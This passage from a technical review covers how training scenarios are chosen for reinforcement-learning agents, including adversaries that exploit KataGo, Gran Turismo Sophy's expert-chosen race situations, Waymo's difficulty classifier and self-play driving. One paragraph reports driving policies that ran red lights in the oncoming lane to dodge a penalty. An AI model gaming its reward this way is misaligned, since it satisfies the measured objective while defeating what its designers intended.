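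Another defence was to change the network. If convolution causes the weakness, a *vision transformer*, which can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer, might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 rounds. The original adversary, which loses to amateurs and had never played against the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 rounds. After retraining, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 rounds.

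The weakness therefore does not require convolution, which counts against part of Wu's early explanation. A transformer could still learn a faulty rule from the same lopsided data. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore rings that neither side knows how to attack. The transformer in this experiment was not trained on added circular positions, so the experiment did not test whether a transformer would learn more from them than a convolutional network would.

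The table compares the circular adversaries trained against each network. A dash means that the paper's summary of results gives no figure.

| Network under attack | Adversary's wins at 4,096 rounds | At 65,536 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before circular positions | 97% | – |
| May 2023, after 5 months of them | 47% | – |
| December 2023, after a year | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024, after 17 months | 75% | 56% |
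| After nine rounds against adversaries | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

Each row has a different adversary, and the later ones had more training or found better strategies, so the rise from 47 to 75 per cent does not mean that KataGo's defence got worse. The May 2024 adversary also won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 rounds, more than the adversary trained against that network did. Because the adversaries differ, the table can't show whether hand-written positions or the nine rounds protected KataGo better. All the defended networks did better than the 2022 network at 4,096 rounds, but none was reliable.

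### Newer networks

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 paper, describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Its average squared error on circular positions was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for a convolutional network, and an adversary's estimated chance of a successful attack was 24 per cent, compared with 70 per cent. Tseng and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of this work, note that the test used a fixed set of positions from the original attack. The results therefore suggest that architecture can reduce the average error, but a network can pass such a test and still lose to an adversary trained specifically against it.

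KataGo released larger networks in May 2024 and again in March and April 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo released transformer networks in the summer of 2026. Tseng and colleagues attacked none of these networks. The announcement says the transformer networks misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results against a trained adversary.

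Two reports from 2026 show that a Go program can be strong in ordinary play and still be vulnerable to attack. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a handicap of two extra stones on the board at the start. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he was not confident he could do so consistently. A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing chaotically, as if they hardly knew the game, even after giving the program nine stones.

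According to 凤凰网's report on the livestream, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke said that people had learned the method from very weak programs trained to beat strong ones. Wang and colleagues found the circular attack this way, but the report does not mention circular groups or identify a particular version of KataGo. In *Go has been un-solved*, a member of the research team says that players reproduced the circular attack in 2023 while giving KataGo nine stones. Ke's remarks suggest that exploits of this kind still work, but testing whether the newest KataGo networks resist them would require training a new adversary against those networks.

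## Gran Turismo Sophy: race situations chosen by an expert driver

A racing program depends on its opponents even more than KataGo does, because it can practise a pass only when another car is in the right place. Sony's researchers had this problem while training Gran Turismo Sophy, a program that drives in the PlayStation game *Gran Turismo Sport*. They asked a retired competitive player of the game which situations the program needed to practise. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) describes how they built those situations into training and what difference this made.

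### Situations that need an opponent's help

Ten times a second, Sophy chooses how hard to accelerate or brake and how far to steer. It receives a map of roughly the next six seconds of track, along with the positions and speeds of nearby cars. A car alone on the track drives through every corner on every lap, so it gets plenty of practice at all of them. Within a day or two of training, Sophy was faster than 95 per cent of the human players in a reference set.

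Racing against others takes skills that a driver may never need during a given lap. A fast car leaves a wake, or *slipstream*, in which a car close behind meets less air resistance. The following car can use the wake to exceed its normal top speed, then pull out and overtake, which drivers call a slingshot pass. This requires a long straight and an opponent just ahead, a combination that may occur a few times in a race or not at all. Wurman and colleagues use the term *exposure problem* for the agent's inability to reach some states unless its opponents happen to cooperate.

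The basic training runs placed Sophy on the track with zero, one, two, three or seven opponents nearby, at random positions, speeds and gaps. According to Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022), these runs taught it to drive in a pack but were ineffective for slipstream passes and race starts. At a race start, the cars are in an exact formation that random placement is unlikely to produce.

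Racing against copies of itself also left Sophy unprepared for drivers who behave differently. A person entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would. If Sophy has only raced cars that brake when it does, it may run into the back of the human's car and get a penalty. Unlike in Go, where one player's mistake helps the other, a driver's mistake in racing can hurt the other driver too. The researchers therefore trained Sophy against a mixture of opponents, including agents from earlier experiments and the slower computer drivers built into the game. An agent trained only against the built-in drivers became too aggressive, and one trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive.

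Opponents can also be too predictable within a situation. If the car ahead always keeps to the right on a straight, Sophy learns to pass only on the left, and a human driver can easily block it by driving on the left.

### From a driver's advice to training data

Wurman and colleagues call their remedy *mixed-scenario training*. It works as follows:

1. The retired driver helps the researchers pick a small number of situations on each track that are likely to decide a race. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the track of the 24 Hours of Le Mans, they used the eight-car start, the slipstream pass, and the final chicane (a tight series of bends) in light traffic.
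2. Engineers turn each situation into a scenario that covers a short time or a short stretch of track. They vary the positions of the cars and the choice of opponents, so that the agent learns a skill rather than one fixed sequence.
3. In the slipstream scenarios, simple scripts drive some of the opponents along chosen lines, such as the left side of the straight. Each script is a *PID controller*, a standard rule that measures how far the car is from its intended line and steers it back. The agent therefore has to learn to pass on both sides.
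4. The training program picks scenarios at random with fixed probabilities. The full-track runs in random traffic stay in the mix, and every scenario remains available throughout training.
5. The program stores the experience from different scenarios in separate tables and takes a fixed share of each training batch from each table.

Sophy's scenarios follow no set order, whereas Salimans and Chen had to move their starting points backward through *Montezuma's Revenge*. Sophy probably doesn't need an order because it earns reward at every step for its progress along the track and can therefore learn something from any starting point.

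The separate tables address the small share of training data that comes from short scenarios. Sophy's algorithm stores up to 10 million recent steps in a *replay buffer* and draws batches of 1,024 from it to update the network. Suppose a slipstream run lasts 20 seconds and a full-track run lasts 150. At ten steps a second, they produce 200 and 1,500 steps per car. If the program runs both equally often, slipstream practice makes up only about 12 per cent of the data.

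That share also fluctuates from batch to batch, and Wurman and colleagues found that the agent often unlearned skills between training stages. With a separate table for slipstream samples, the engineers could set their share at 25 per cent, for example, so that every batch contained 256 of them. They could then change how much a situation counted in training without changing how often the agent practised it. Sophy used eight to ten such tables, and the team tuned both the practice proportions and the batch proportions by trying different values.

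At Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 kilometres an hour, the program also selected some starting points automatically. When the agent lost control during a test run, the program saved the state from shortly before and started extra practice episodes there. It limited the number of these episodes so that they would not displace the other scenarios.

### What each part contributed

To measure each part's contribution, the researchers trained versions of Sophy without that part. Four cars driven by each version raced four cars driven by a slightly less competitive Sophy. A race awards 39 points in total, so an even result is 19.5 points per side.

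| Training | Average team score | Difference from full method |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 19.73 | – |
| No scripted opponents | 19.41 | −0.32 |
| No slipstream scenarios | 18.57 | −1.16 |
| No slipstream scenarios and only one replay table | 16.73 | −3.00 |
| No passing reward | 14.88 | −4.85 |

Wurman and colleagues do not state how many races or *seeds* (training runs that differ only in their random starting values) these scores come from. In two related comparisons, each score is an average over ten races. If the same is true here, the difference for scripted opponents is about three points in total across the ten races, which one car could gain or lose in a single race. The larger differences are more convincing, but they also lack a measure of uncertainty.

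In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, a referee asked for 8 to 16 seeds in the main comparisons. The team replied that it could run only five because each experiment occupied 10 to 20 consoles for 7 to 12 days. The game runs only in real time, so the researchers could not speed up training, although each console could run up to 20 cars at once.

Removing the slipstream scenarios lowered the score, and merging the replay tables as well lowered it by another 1.84 points. Neither version had slipstream scenarios, so the extra loss presumably came from other skills, such as starts or driving in traffic. The researchers did not report a version with one table and all the scenarios, which would have shown the effect of the tables in the full method.

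Removing the passing reward hurt performance most. Without it, Sophy earns reward mainly for its progress around the track, and it can collect plenty by following a fast opponent without risking a collision. The passing reward is proportional to the distance Sophy gains on a nearby car, and it penalises Sophy for any distance it loses. The slipstream scenarios put Sophy in an opponent's wake often enough to learn the manoeuvre, and the passing reward gives it an incentive to complete the manoeuvre, so neither can replace the other. The larger drop from removing the passing reward does not show that rewards matter more than scenarios in general, because that reward affects every part of the track and the researchers removed only one kind of scenario.

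A team score is also an imprecise measure of a skill that the agent may hardly use in a race. Wurman and colleagues therefore tested slipstream passing directly, with five seeds for each version. The full method succeeded more often than the versions trained without scripted opponents or without slipstream scenarios. They plotted the success rates but didn't print the values, so the advantage is hard to state exactly. Even with the full method, the agent's success rate rose and fell as training continued.

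None of these comparisons tests the driver's advice against another way of choosing situations. Slipstreaming is a well-known racing tactic, so the engineers might have thought of it themselves. The results support practising the chosen situations, but they don't show how much the driver's advice improved the choice.

### Separating the tables from the starting points

A later experiment, in *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (Kompella, Walsh and colleagues, 2022), gives cleaner evidence about the replay tables. Its program sorts experience by what happens during an episode instead of by the episode's starting scenario. A person defines an important event, and the program copies the steps leading up to it into a separate table.

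The test used a fairly straight 1,700-metre section of Sarthe. The agent started behind one of the game's built-in drivers and had to finish the section in front. One table stored data from the 10 seconds before the agent entered a strong slipstream, and another stored data from the 15 seconds before a win. The agent practised the same scenario in every run, so the comparison isolates the effect of giving some of the resulting data more weight.

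With the event tables, all five runs were winning consistently by epoch 110, where an epoch is a fixed block of training. With ordinary sampling, five runs took between 70 and 505 epochs to start winning. The event tables made learning more reliable, though the fastest ordinary run was just as quick. The advantage depended on how the person defined an event, and it shrank when the researchers counted almost any slipstream or only an extremely strong one.

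Kompella and colleagues also used a table to help keep a lone car on the track. As the agent improves, it leaves the track so rarely that the training data contain few examples of the penalty, and it starts cutting corners again. They reserved 1 per cent of the training data for episodes in which the car left the track and recovered. Late in training, 88.9 per cent of the tested policies completed their laps without a penalty, compared with 74.7 per cent under ordinary sampling. The best laps with the table were about 0.15 seconds slower on average, in a lap of nearly two minutes.

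### Losing in July and winning in October

In July 2021, four copies of Sophy raced four of the world's best *Gran Turismo* players on three tracks. First place earned ten points and last place one, and points counted double at Sarthe. Sophy won the first two races, but human drivers took first and second at Sarthe, and the human team won 86–70. In October, the same players raced an improved Sophy on the same tracks and lost 104–52.

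Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) describes three faults behind the July defeat. One car spun off because it switched mid-corner between two policies, one for driving alone and one for traffic. The team replaced both policies with a single one in a deeper network, and rebalanced the scenarios so that it trained on both kinds of driving.

Sophy had also failed to catch the leaders, although it was faster than they were when driving alone. The team suspected that it slowed down whenever it could see another car, even far ahead, and confirmed this by testing it with an opponent about 60 metres in front. The replay buffer contained very few examples of opponents 30 to 75 metres ahead, and the network relied too heavily on an input that indicated only whether a car was within 75 metres. The researchers added scenarios at those distances and removed the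 input, so the improvement could have come from either change.

The third fault appeared on the last lap at Sarthe. One of the Sophy cars overtook Tomoaki Yamanaka with a slingshot pass, then braked and let him retake the position. Its training opponents had been too weak to catch up once they fell behind, so it had little experience of a rival fighting back. The team trained stronger opponents and added a test that reproduced Yamanaka's pass.

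The rematch therefore tested the new scenarios together with a new network, different inputs, adjusted rewards, stronger opponents and a better selection procedure. The system did improve, since the team told the referees that its October policies consistently beat the July ones. But nobody reran the July system with only the scenarios changed, so the 34-point gain cannot be credited to the scenarios alone.

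One referee thought people had guided almost every part of the project, including the inputs, reward, opponents and choice of final policy. The researchers agreed that human judgement had been necessary, partly because racing's rules of sportsmanship are loosely defined and partly because people drive differently from the programs Sophy trained against.

### What only human opponents revealed

The choice of the final policy shows how hard it is to list every important situation in advance. Training produced thousands of saved policies, some better at slipstream passing and others at chicanes. The researchers filtered them by speed and collisions, tested them on a set of racing skills, and had the best ones race each other. Only the last few candidates raced against human testers.

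Those testers found a weakness that the earlier tests had missed. Some of the agents moved aside unnecessarily when a human driver lunged towards them from a safe distance. Other programs had never lunged at them this way in practice or testing, and the scripted opponents could not reveal the weakness because they followed lines that the researchers had already thought to include.

The start at Sarthe caused similar trouble. Eight copies of Sophy could get through the first chicane fairly smoothly, but with human drivers the start was always chaotic. For the October race, the team used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the Sophy car in first position collided with a human driver, slid off the track and fell to last place, but recovered to win.

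### Sophy since the championship races

Sony first let the public race Sophy in *Gran Turismo 7* during a limited trial in early 2023. Sophy could drive only a few cars on a few tracks, and Sony made it easier to beat by giving it slower cars, according to *Gran Turismo Looks to Bring Superhuman AI Racer to More Cars* (Ismail, 2023). By September 2026, Sophy 2.1 was also available in some custom races, according to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). HeadTopics' *Gran Turismo 7 Spec IV Update Teil 2* (2026) reports that a December 2026 update moves Sophy 3.0 from a paid add-on into the base game and extends it to more tracks and wet conditions.

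Sony has kept the practice scenarios while making the agent easier to direct. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Sophy whose driving style a user can adjust after training. Each training episode uses different weights for extra rewards, such as one for saving tyres, and the network receives those weights as an input. The user can later set the weights to suit a race. Saving fuel or tyres let the car go up to 60 per cent longer before a pit stop, but added two to three seconds to each lap.

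Capobianco and colleagues still found separate replay tables important for *Gran Turismo*, but event tables made almost no difference in *Horizon Forbidden West*, an adventure game in which their agent fights robotic animals. Those tables grouped the data by fighting style rather than by situation. The result therefore does not contradict the earlier racing experiments, but it suggests that the benefit depends on the game and on how people divide the data.

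Experts originally tuned the reward by hand, but other work has begun to automate its design. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used general-purpose AI models to turn short written descriptions into reward functions, and agents trained with these learned to race in reverse and to drift through corners.

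## Untrained people and a difficulty classifier as choosers of training scenarios

Sophy's engineers could ask an expert driver which race situations to practise. Many projects have no such expert, and a self-driving company records far more traffic than any expert could look through. Researchers have therefore let people with less expertise guide an agent's practice, or trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into classes, to find the hard cases. The studies of these two approaches used different tasks, so they don't show which approach chooses better, but most compare the choices with those of a simpler method.

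### Ten decisions during training

In *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2022) built a tool that lets a user change a task's difficulty while the agent learns it, and tried it on three tasks. In GridWorld, the agent crosses a grid to a goal and loses a point if it hits one of up to five obstacles. In Wall-Jumper, it must get over a wall up to 8 units high, and it needs a movable block for the highest walls. In SparseCrawler, a body with four jointed limbs must reach a moving target, and a larger target radius makes the task harder.

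At ten evenly spaced points in training, the user looks at the agent's progress and makes the task easier or harder, or leaves it unchanged. The agent gets no reward for partial progress, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

In GridWorld, agents that faced all five obstacles from the start rarely succeeded in training, and in later tests they failed when there were more than three. When users added and removed obstacles during training, agents learned to handle all five. In SparseCrawler, the user-guided agent moved faster and reached the target more often, while the agent trained without guidance reached only nearby targets.

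The Wall-Jumper experiment compared user-guided training with an automatic schedule that raised the wall at fixed intervals. Under the schedule, the walls were low for the first 3 million of 5 million steps, and the agent became good at jumping straight over them. Higher walls required it to find the block first, which took extra steps, and each step incurred a small penalty. The agent failed to adapt, and its performance on the highest wall fell. Two user-guided runs did much better than the schedule. One also clearly beat an agent that had trained on the final task throughout, but the other only matched it.

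All the agents in a task trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison counts the time spent on easier levels. Narvekar and colleagues point out that some studies leave this time out, which makes a curriculum look better than it is. The users spent little time themselves. For SparseCrawler, they made ten adjustments during about three hours of training.

The automatic schedule was a weak baseline, however, because it depended on elapsed training time and ignored the agent's results. A program that lowered the wall whenever the agent began to fail might have done as well as a person. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small but don't give the number of participants. With two guided runs in Wall-Jumper, we can't tell whether one user chose better than the other or the training happened to go better.

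### Rules written in a single session

People can also give an agent instructions before training begins. In *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, Silva and Gombolay (2021) convert a person's "if–then" rules into a neural network that reinforcement learning can improve.

Suppose someone wants to balance a pole on a cart and writes, "If the cart is right of centre, move left; otherwise, move right." The method turns the condition into

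$$D = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(x-c)}},$$

where $x$ is the cart's position, $c$ is the threshold (here 0) and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the rule switches. With $\alpha = 1$ and the cart 2 units to the right, $D$ is 0.88, so the agent moves left with probability 0.88 and right with probability 0.12. Training then adjusts the threshold, the sharpness and the influence of each input. The network can also grow new conditions where the original rules leave it undecided.

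Fifteen people tried this on a simulation in which two drones track two wildfires. They built their rules from prepared conditions, such as whether a fire lay to the west or which drone was closest to it. The whole session took about 45 minutes. The score was the negative distance between drones and fires, so closer to zero is better.

| Starting policy | Median score before training | Median score after training |
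|---|---|---|
| Participants' rules | −23 | −7.9 |
| Random network of the same type | −87 | −52 |

The participants' rules did better before training than the random network did after it. The often-quoted p = 0.011 compares the two kinds of agent after training. In a separate test, training significantly improved the participants' policies (p < 0.01).

The participants were aged 21 to 29 and mostly studied computer science. Their experience with robots and strategy games made no apparent difference. The researchers had already decided that direction and distance mattered, so the conditions participants chose from contained much of the relevant knowledge. The study therefore shows that people can assemble a useful starting policy from good components. It did not test whether they could identify the situations an agent needs to practise, although a drone that flies towards fires from the first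 episode will get more practice near them.

Bad rules can cancel the benefit. Silva and Gombolay took rules written by one of the researchers and reversed parts of them at random. In a small combat task from the game *StarCraft II*, the score fell from 8.9 to between 4.1 and 5.9, still far above the −1.3 from a random start. In a simulated moon landing, it fell from 86 to between 45 and 50, no better than the 55 from a random start.

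People can also spend effort on situations that hardly matter. In *Where to Add Actions in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2017) have the program choose where to ask for help. They consider tasks with a vast range of possible actions, such as all possible pieces of text, where the agent can use only the actions people have given it so far. A tutoring program, for instance, might have three written hints for each exercise. Their method, *Expected Local Improvement*, asks a person for another action in the states where a new one should help most. The program thus chooses the situation and the person supplies the response, whereas Go players gave KataGo situations and left the moves to the program. The method worked well in simulated tasks, some with over a million actions, even when the experts were poor. But the experts were simulated too, so the tests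 don't show how well real people would answer.

### Predicting which recorded drives are hard

Waymo, a self-driving company, has more recorded driving than its staff could sort by hand, and most of it is uneventful. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) estimated that in half of a random sample, the Waymo car was the only road user moving. In another quarter, other road users were moving but not necessarily close enough to matter.

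Their *difficulty model* estimates how hard a recorded situation is. It uses data that Waymo already produces when it tests new versions of its driving software:

1. Engineers cut the recordings into ten-second segments and replay them in a simulator, with an experimental driving program in control of the Waymo car.
2. People review selected simulations. A segment counts as difficult if the program caused a collision or a near miss. This gave 5,600 difficult examples, to which the researchers added 80,000 others.
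3. A neural network condenses each original recording into a list of numbers. It works from two overhead pictures, one of the car's path and one of the road and the other road users' paths.
4. A second network learns to predict from those numbers whether the simulation went badly, and gives the segment a score between 0 and 1.

Once trained, the model can score a new segment without simulating it, which saves a great deal of computing. The training examples came from several driving programs in several areas, so the score should reflect the situation more than the faults of any one program. The score only ranks segments, so 0.5 does not mean a 50 per cent chance of a collision.

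The researchers then used the scores to train a different driving program on more than 5 million segments, or on samples of them. This program learned by imitation. Training pushed it towards driving that a second network could not distinguish from the recorded driving.

They tried three ways of favouring hard segments, each using a tenth of the data. One used only the hardest tenth. Another used all levels of difficulty but gave most weight to the hardest. The third changed the mix gradually. It sorted the segments into ten equal groups by difficulty and gave group $k$ the weight

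$$q_k(t) = f_k + (1-f_k)\,\alpha^t$$

at training step $t$, where $f_k$ is the group's average difficulty score and $\alpha = 0.999975$. All the weights are 1 at the start, so every group supplies 10 per cent of the examples. By step 200,000, the hardest group supplies about 35 per cent and the easiest about 1 per cent.

The table gives the percentage of ordinary test segments in which something went wrong. A route failure means the car left its planned road. The last column also counts cases where the car left the drivable surface.

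| Training data | Collision | Route failure | Any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46 | 1.38 | 3.33 |
| Random tenth | 1.50 | 1.34 | 3.28 |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15 | 1.14 | 5.91 |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23 | 1.33 | 3.10 |
| A tenth, mostly hard | 1.17 | 1.35 | 3.07 |
| A tenth, gradually harder | 1.25 | 1.19 | 2.92 |

Bronstein and colleagues report 15 per cent fewer collisions and 14 per cent better route adherence than when training on all the data. These figures match the results of the gradual schedule, not those of training on the hardest tenth alone, which barely changed route failures. The schedule prevented about two collisions and two route failures per thousand segments. The drop in collisions is about twice its standard error, which is fairly convincing, but the drop in route failures is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

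The classifier also accounts for little of the saving in data, because training on a random tenth of the data worked as well as training on all of it. The classifier helped by reducing collisions for a given amount of data.

The results show a trade-off between hard and easier segments, as the mismatch between practice and ordinary starts would suggest. On the hardest segments, training on the two more extreme selections led to far fewer collisions than training on the random tenth or with the gradual schedule. On the easier segments, it worked no better than training on the random tenth, and sometimes worse, particularly for following the route and staying on the road. The program trained only on the hardest tenth travelled 78 per cent as far as the recorded driver, compared with 81 per cent after training on everything. The gradual schedule produced a smaller gain on hard segments but avoided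 the losses on easy ones.

### Adding a reward for avoiding collisions

A program that only imitates has no direct measure of how bad a collision is. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used the same difficulty model but combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Their program maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s))\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a|s)\big].$$

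$Q(s,a)$ is the program's estimate of future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is a bonus for varied choices. The last term encourages the program to give high probability to the actions in the recordings $\mathcal{D}$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that imitation. The reward contains only penalties for getting too close to other road users or the edge of the road. Both imitation and the reward guide the program in situations covered by the recordings, but it has to rely mainly on the reward in other situations.

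They trained four methods on three sets of data: all 6.4 million segments, 400,000 from the hardest 10 per cent of a separate collection, and 40,000 from the hardest 1 per cent of that collection. Each cell below gives the failure rate in per cent on the hardest 1 per cent of test segments, then on the hardest 10 per cent. A failure is a collision or leaving the road.

| Method | Trained on everything | Trained on hardest 10% | Trained on hardest 1% |
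|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 9.74 / 6.72 | 5.79 / 3.45 | 7.66 / 7.84 |
| Imitation with a second network | 7.28 / 4.22 | 4.21 / 2.57 | 4.24 / 3.16 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 5.29 / 4.64 | 4.33 / 4.11 | 4.15 / 3.87 |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 3.72 / 2.88 | 2.59 / 2.01 | 3.61 / 2.96 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the data cut the combined method's failures by about 30 per cent on both test sets. With that training data, the combined method also failed 38 per cent less often than the better form of imitation on the hardest test segments. In one of Waymo's example animations, a pedestrian gets out of a double-parked car. The imitating program passes too close and causes a collision, while the combined program leaves more room.

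Narrowing the training set from the hardest tenth to the hardest hundredth removed most of the benefit for the combined method. The smaller set may have contained too few ordinary situations, or too few examples overall. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, and each average comes from only three training runs.

The gain on hard segments did not carry over to driving in general. After training on the hardest tenth, the combined method failed in 2.81 per cent of all test segments and the better form of imitation in 2.45 per cent. That difference is slightly larger than either method's standard deviation across its three runs, so it is only weak evidence that imitation was better. The combined method's progress along the route also fell, from 95 per cent of the recorded driver's distance to 88 per cent when it trained on the hardest tenth and 75 per cent when it trained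 on the hardest hundredth. Its reward did not include progress, and a further experiment suggested that adding a small reward for progress would help without much loss of safety.

Some of the remaining failures came from the simulator. The other road users repeated their recorded movements, so they could not react if the program drove differently from the original car. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of each method. A replayed road user ran into the car for this reason in 15 of the combined method's failures, compared with 6 of imitation's.

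### The judgement behind the scores

The classifier replaces people in searching millions of segments, but people still decide what it looks for. Waymo's staff decided that collisions and near misses count as difficulty, and reviewers applied that definition to individual simulations. Bronstein and colleagues acknowledge that the labels leave out traffic violations and discomfort and ignore how severe an accident was, so a scratched bumper counts the same as a struck pedestrian.

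The recorded driving also contains human judgement. It came from human drivers and from driving software that Waymo had already tested thoroughly, and both studies used it as the example to imitate. Selecting hard segments gives more weight to what the drivers and the software did in difficult moments, so the result depends on how well they handled those moments.

The same model also chose the hard test segments, so any kind of danger it fails to detect is missing from both the extra practice and the hardest test sets. The ordinary test set includes such cases only as often as they occur on the road. The model can also rank only what the fleet has recorded, while a person can invent a situation that nobody has driven through yet.

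### Self-play without selected scenarios

A third possibility is to generate so much varied traffic that hard situations turn up without anyone choosing them. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simulator called Gigaflow. One neural network controls every moving road user, up to 150 in each simulated world, on eight synthetic maps. Each starts at a random place and drives to random destinations. Random reward settings make some drivers cautious and others willing to run red lights, and no driver can see another's settings. The researchers wrote no traffic scenarios and used no human driving data.

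The largest training runs covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated price of less than $5 per million kilometres, they cost less than $8,000 each. The resulting policy beat the best earlier programs on three standard driving tests, although each of those programs had specialised in one test. In one test, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

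Sheer volume of driving did replace deliberate practice for some rare skills. In one test, an accident blocks all but one lane of a motorway and every car has to merge. The policy could not do this reliably after 3 million kilometres of training but could after about 90 million. Learning to merge three streams of traffic around closed roads took the full 1.6 billion kilometres.

Even this system was selective about what it learned from. As the policy improved, most of its experience became routine driving with predictable results, so the training program discarded up to 80 per cent of the samples and kept those in which an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. It sampled situations without preference and then selected from the resulting data, much as Sophy's replay tables gave some experiences more weight. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not test whether adding hard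 scenarios would improve their method, so their results show only that high scores are possible without them.

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo's public data, drawn with equal probability. In new scenes, 99.8 per cent of the drivers reached their goals. Yet about 9 per cent of the scenes contained at least one failure, because a scene has many drivers and any of them can fail. Roundabouts, which are uncommon in the data, were prominent among the worst cases.

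The researchers then designed 13 scenes by hand in which the drivers' goals lay behind them, so that they had to turn round or reverse. Fewer than 2 per cent of goals in the original data require this. The policy's success rate on these scenes was 53.5 per cent, and 15 minutes of extra training on them raised it to 100 per cent. This is the most direct evidence here that a few human-chosen scenarios can fix a weakness left by uniform sampling. But the final test seems to have used the same 13 scenes, so the policy may have learned these particular manoeuvres without learning to turn round elsewhere. The paper also does not report whether ordinary driving got worse.

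Other failures have nothing to do with the choice of scenarios. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies in a similar way to Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the system in a real car. Their two policies scored 30 and 29 out of 100 on one standard set of routes, compared with Gigaflow's 93. The cars often drove through stop signs when no other vehicle was coming, because nothing in the reward required them to stop. Some avoided the penalty for running a red light by passing it in the oncoming lane, where the penalty did not apply. More practice at junctions would only have reinforced these habits. The networks were also about ten times smaller than Gigaflow's and trained on far less driving, so the scores are not a fair test of self-play in general.

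Self-play can also produce driving that works among copies of the same program but surprises people. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using such policies on real roads. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) adds a small amount of recorded human driving to self-play, and its agents collided in fewer than 1.5 per cent of tests, whether they drove with each other or with replayed human drivers. However, recordings of experts contain few examples of situations that experts rarely get into. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives the example of a car that starts too close to the edge of the road. A policy trained on expert recordings drifts off, while a policy trained by self-play steers back because it was often in that position during training.

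The other cars may not have to learn as well. In *DriveZero* (2026), letting the policy control up to ten other vehicles gave no consistent advantage over training one learning car among programmed traffic, even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates. PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving software, promotes self-play as a source of the safety-critical moments that are rare in real driving, but a company's description of its own product is weak evidence of how well this works.

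### Simple rules against automatic selection

*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes closest to comparing choosers directly. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues trained self-play drivers on the same public Waymo scenes in three ways: drawing scenes uniformly, following one of several fixed rules written by the researchers, and letting a program favour the scenes it currently rated most useful. The fixed rules favoured scenes with many vehicles, few vehicles, fast traffic or widely spaced traffic.

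One of the automatic scores is

$$U = p\,(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of drivers in the scene that reach their goals. The score is highest, at 0.25, when half of them succeed. It falls to about 0.01 when 99 per cent succeed, so the program spends little time on scenes it has mastered.

With 1,000 training scenes, automatic selection reached a 99 per cent success rate on new scenes a billion steps earlier than uniform sampling, cutting training time by 77 per cent. It needed 40 per cent less training than the rule favouring scenes with few vehicles and 66 per cent less than the rule favouring scenes with many vehicles. With 80,000 scenes, the best automatic method needed 72 per cent fewer steps than uniform sampling, but the rule favouring scenes with many vehicles did just as well without a running record of the agent's results.

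Bronstein and colleagues mention that removing scenes with few other road users might replace Waymo's difficulty classifier, but they did not test this. Much of their data showed nearly empty roads, so such a rule could plausibly achieve part of the classifier's gain.

Koprulu and colleagues measured how quickly the drivers reached a high average, not how well they handled the rarest cases. The score above is zero when every driver in a scene fails or every driver succeeds. The program sometimes returns to neglected scenes, but the score does not raise the priority of a scene that no driver can yet solve. A person who recognises the scene as important could keep it in the practice set, or design an easier version to start from. The study had no human choosers, so it does not show how often people would pick such scenes correctly.

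## Human takeovers during robot training

A physical robot cannot simply be loaded into a chosen state, so trainers give much of their guidance during practice, by taking the controls when the robot gets into trouble. This approach began as a response to a flaw in plain imitation learning.

### How copying errors grow

Once a copying policy strays into a state that no recording covers, it is more likely to make further mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that the policy's total cost can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the probability that the policy chooses wrongly in the demonstrator's states, $T$ is the number of steps in the task, and each step's cost is at most 1.

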